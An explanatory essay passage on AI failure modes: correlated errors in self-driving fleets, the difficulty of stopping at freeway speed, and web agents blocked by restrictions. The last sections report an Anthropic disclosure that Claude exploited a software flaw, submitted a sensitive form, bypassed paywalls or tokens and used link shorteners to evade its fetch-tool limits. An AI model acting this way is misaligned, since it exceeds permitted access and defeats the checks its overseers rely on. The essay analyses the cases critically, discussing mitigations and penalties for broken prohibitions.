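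Cars in a fleet that run the same software are also likely to make the same mistakes. If one human driver in a hundred would misread a set of cones, and drivers err independently, the chance that three in a row misread them is one in a million. But if one car in the fleet misreads the cones and drives in, the next two are likely to follow. This makes a rare failure more serious, though it also means that one successful correction can fix every car.

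The average does not show whether the ban made people safer. Some passengers will have travelled with human drivers instead, which would mean more injuries if Waymo's cars were as safe on freeways as they are overall. Finding out would require crash rates for freeways alone, with separate figures for closures.

### Stopping on a freeway

A chatbot that does not know an answer can decline to give one, and a robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a car at highway speed cannot stop as quickly or safely. At 65 miles an hour, it covers 29 metres every second and needs about 140 metres to stop with moderate braking (3 metres per second squared), compared with 21 metres from 25 miles an hour. Once stopped, it is an obstacle in a lane where other drivers do not expect one.

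To stop safely, the car usually has to reach the shoulder. It must detect the problem early, keep driving well enough to change lanes, and find gaps in the traffic. If the manoeuvre takes ten seconds, the car travels almost 300 metres at full speed before it begins to brake. Near a construction zone, the shoulder may be closed or occupied by workers. The car must therefore keep driving competently for some time after detecting that it cannot interpret its surroundings.

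In a traffic break, a driver should slow down and stay behind the police officers, so stopping may be the wrong response. Two or three slow vehicles ahead are normally a reason to overtake, but not when they are police vehicles holding back traffic. A detector that looks only for unfamiliar objects might not flag the situation, because the car has encountered police vehicles and slow traffic many times.

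### Working around a restriction

Agents on the web can also be blocked, for example by a login page, a fee or a limit on what a tool can fetch. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of unintended action by Claude on real systems. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

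Anthropic disclosed four unintended behaviors that occurred during evaluations of Claude models, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum. In most of the cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and found a way around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

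Users often want agents to persist. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, an agent that tried again or found another route scored higher on robustness. But an error message may mean that a server is busy or that the agent lacks permission, and if the instructions don't specify which routes are allowed, the agent has to guess. Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, actions and network access might have prevented some of the cases. But it points out that users give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and separate classifiers.

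The rule for penalising wrong answers also applies to broken prohibitions. If breaking a prohibition is 99 times as bad as finishing the task is good, going ahead is worthwhile only when the action is more than 99% likely to be allowed. If training rewards finished tasks but never penalises broken prohibitions, a model can gain by trying to get around every restriction.

Unlike a car, a web agent can nearly always stop and ask without putting anyone in danger. Its developer can therefore require the agent to be very certain before it goes past a restriction, and the main downside will be some unfinished tasks and more questions for the user.
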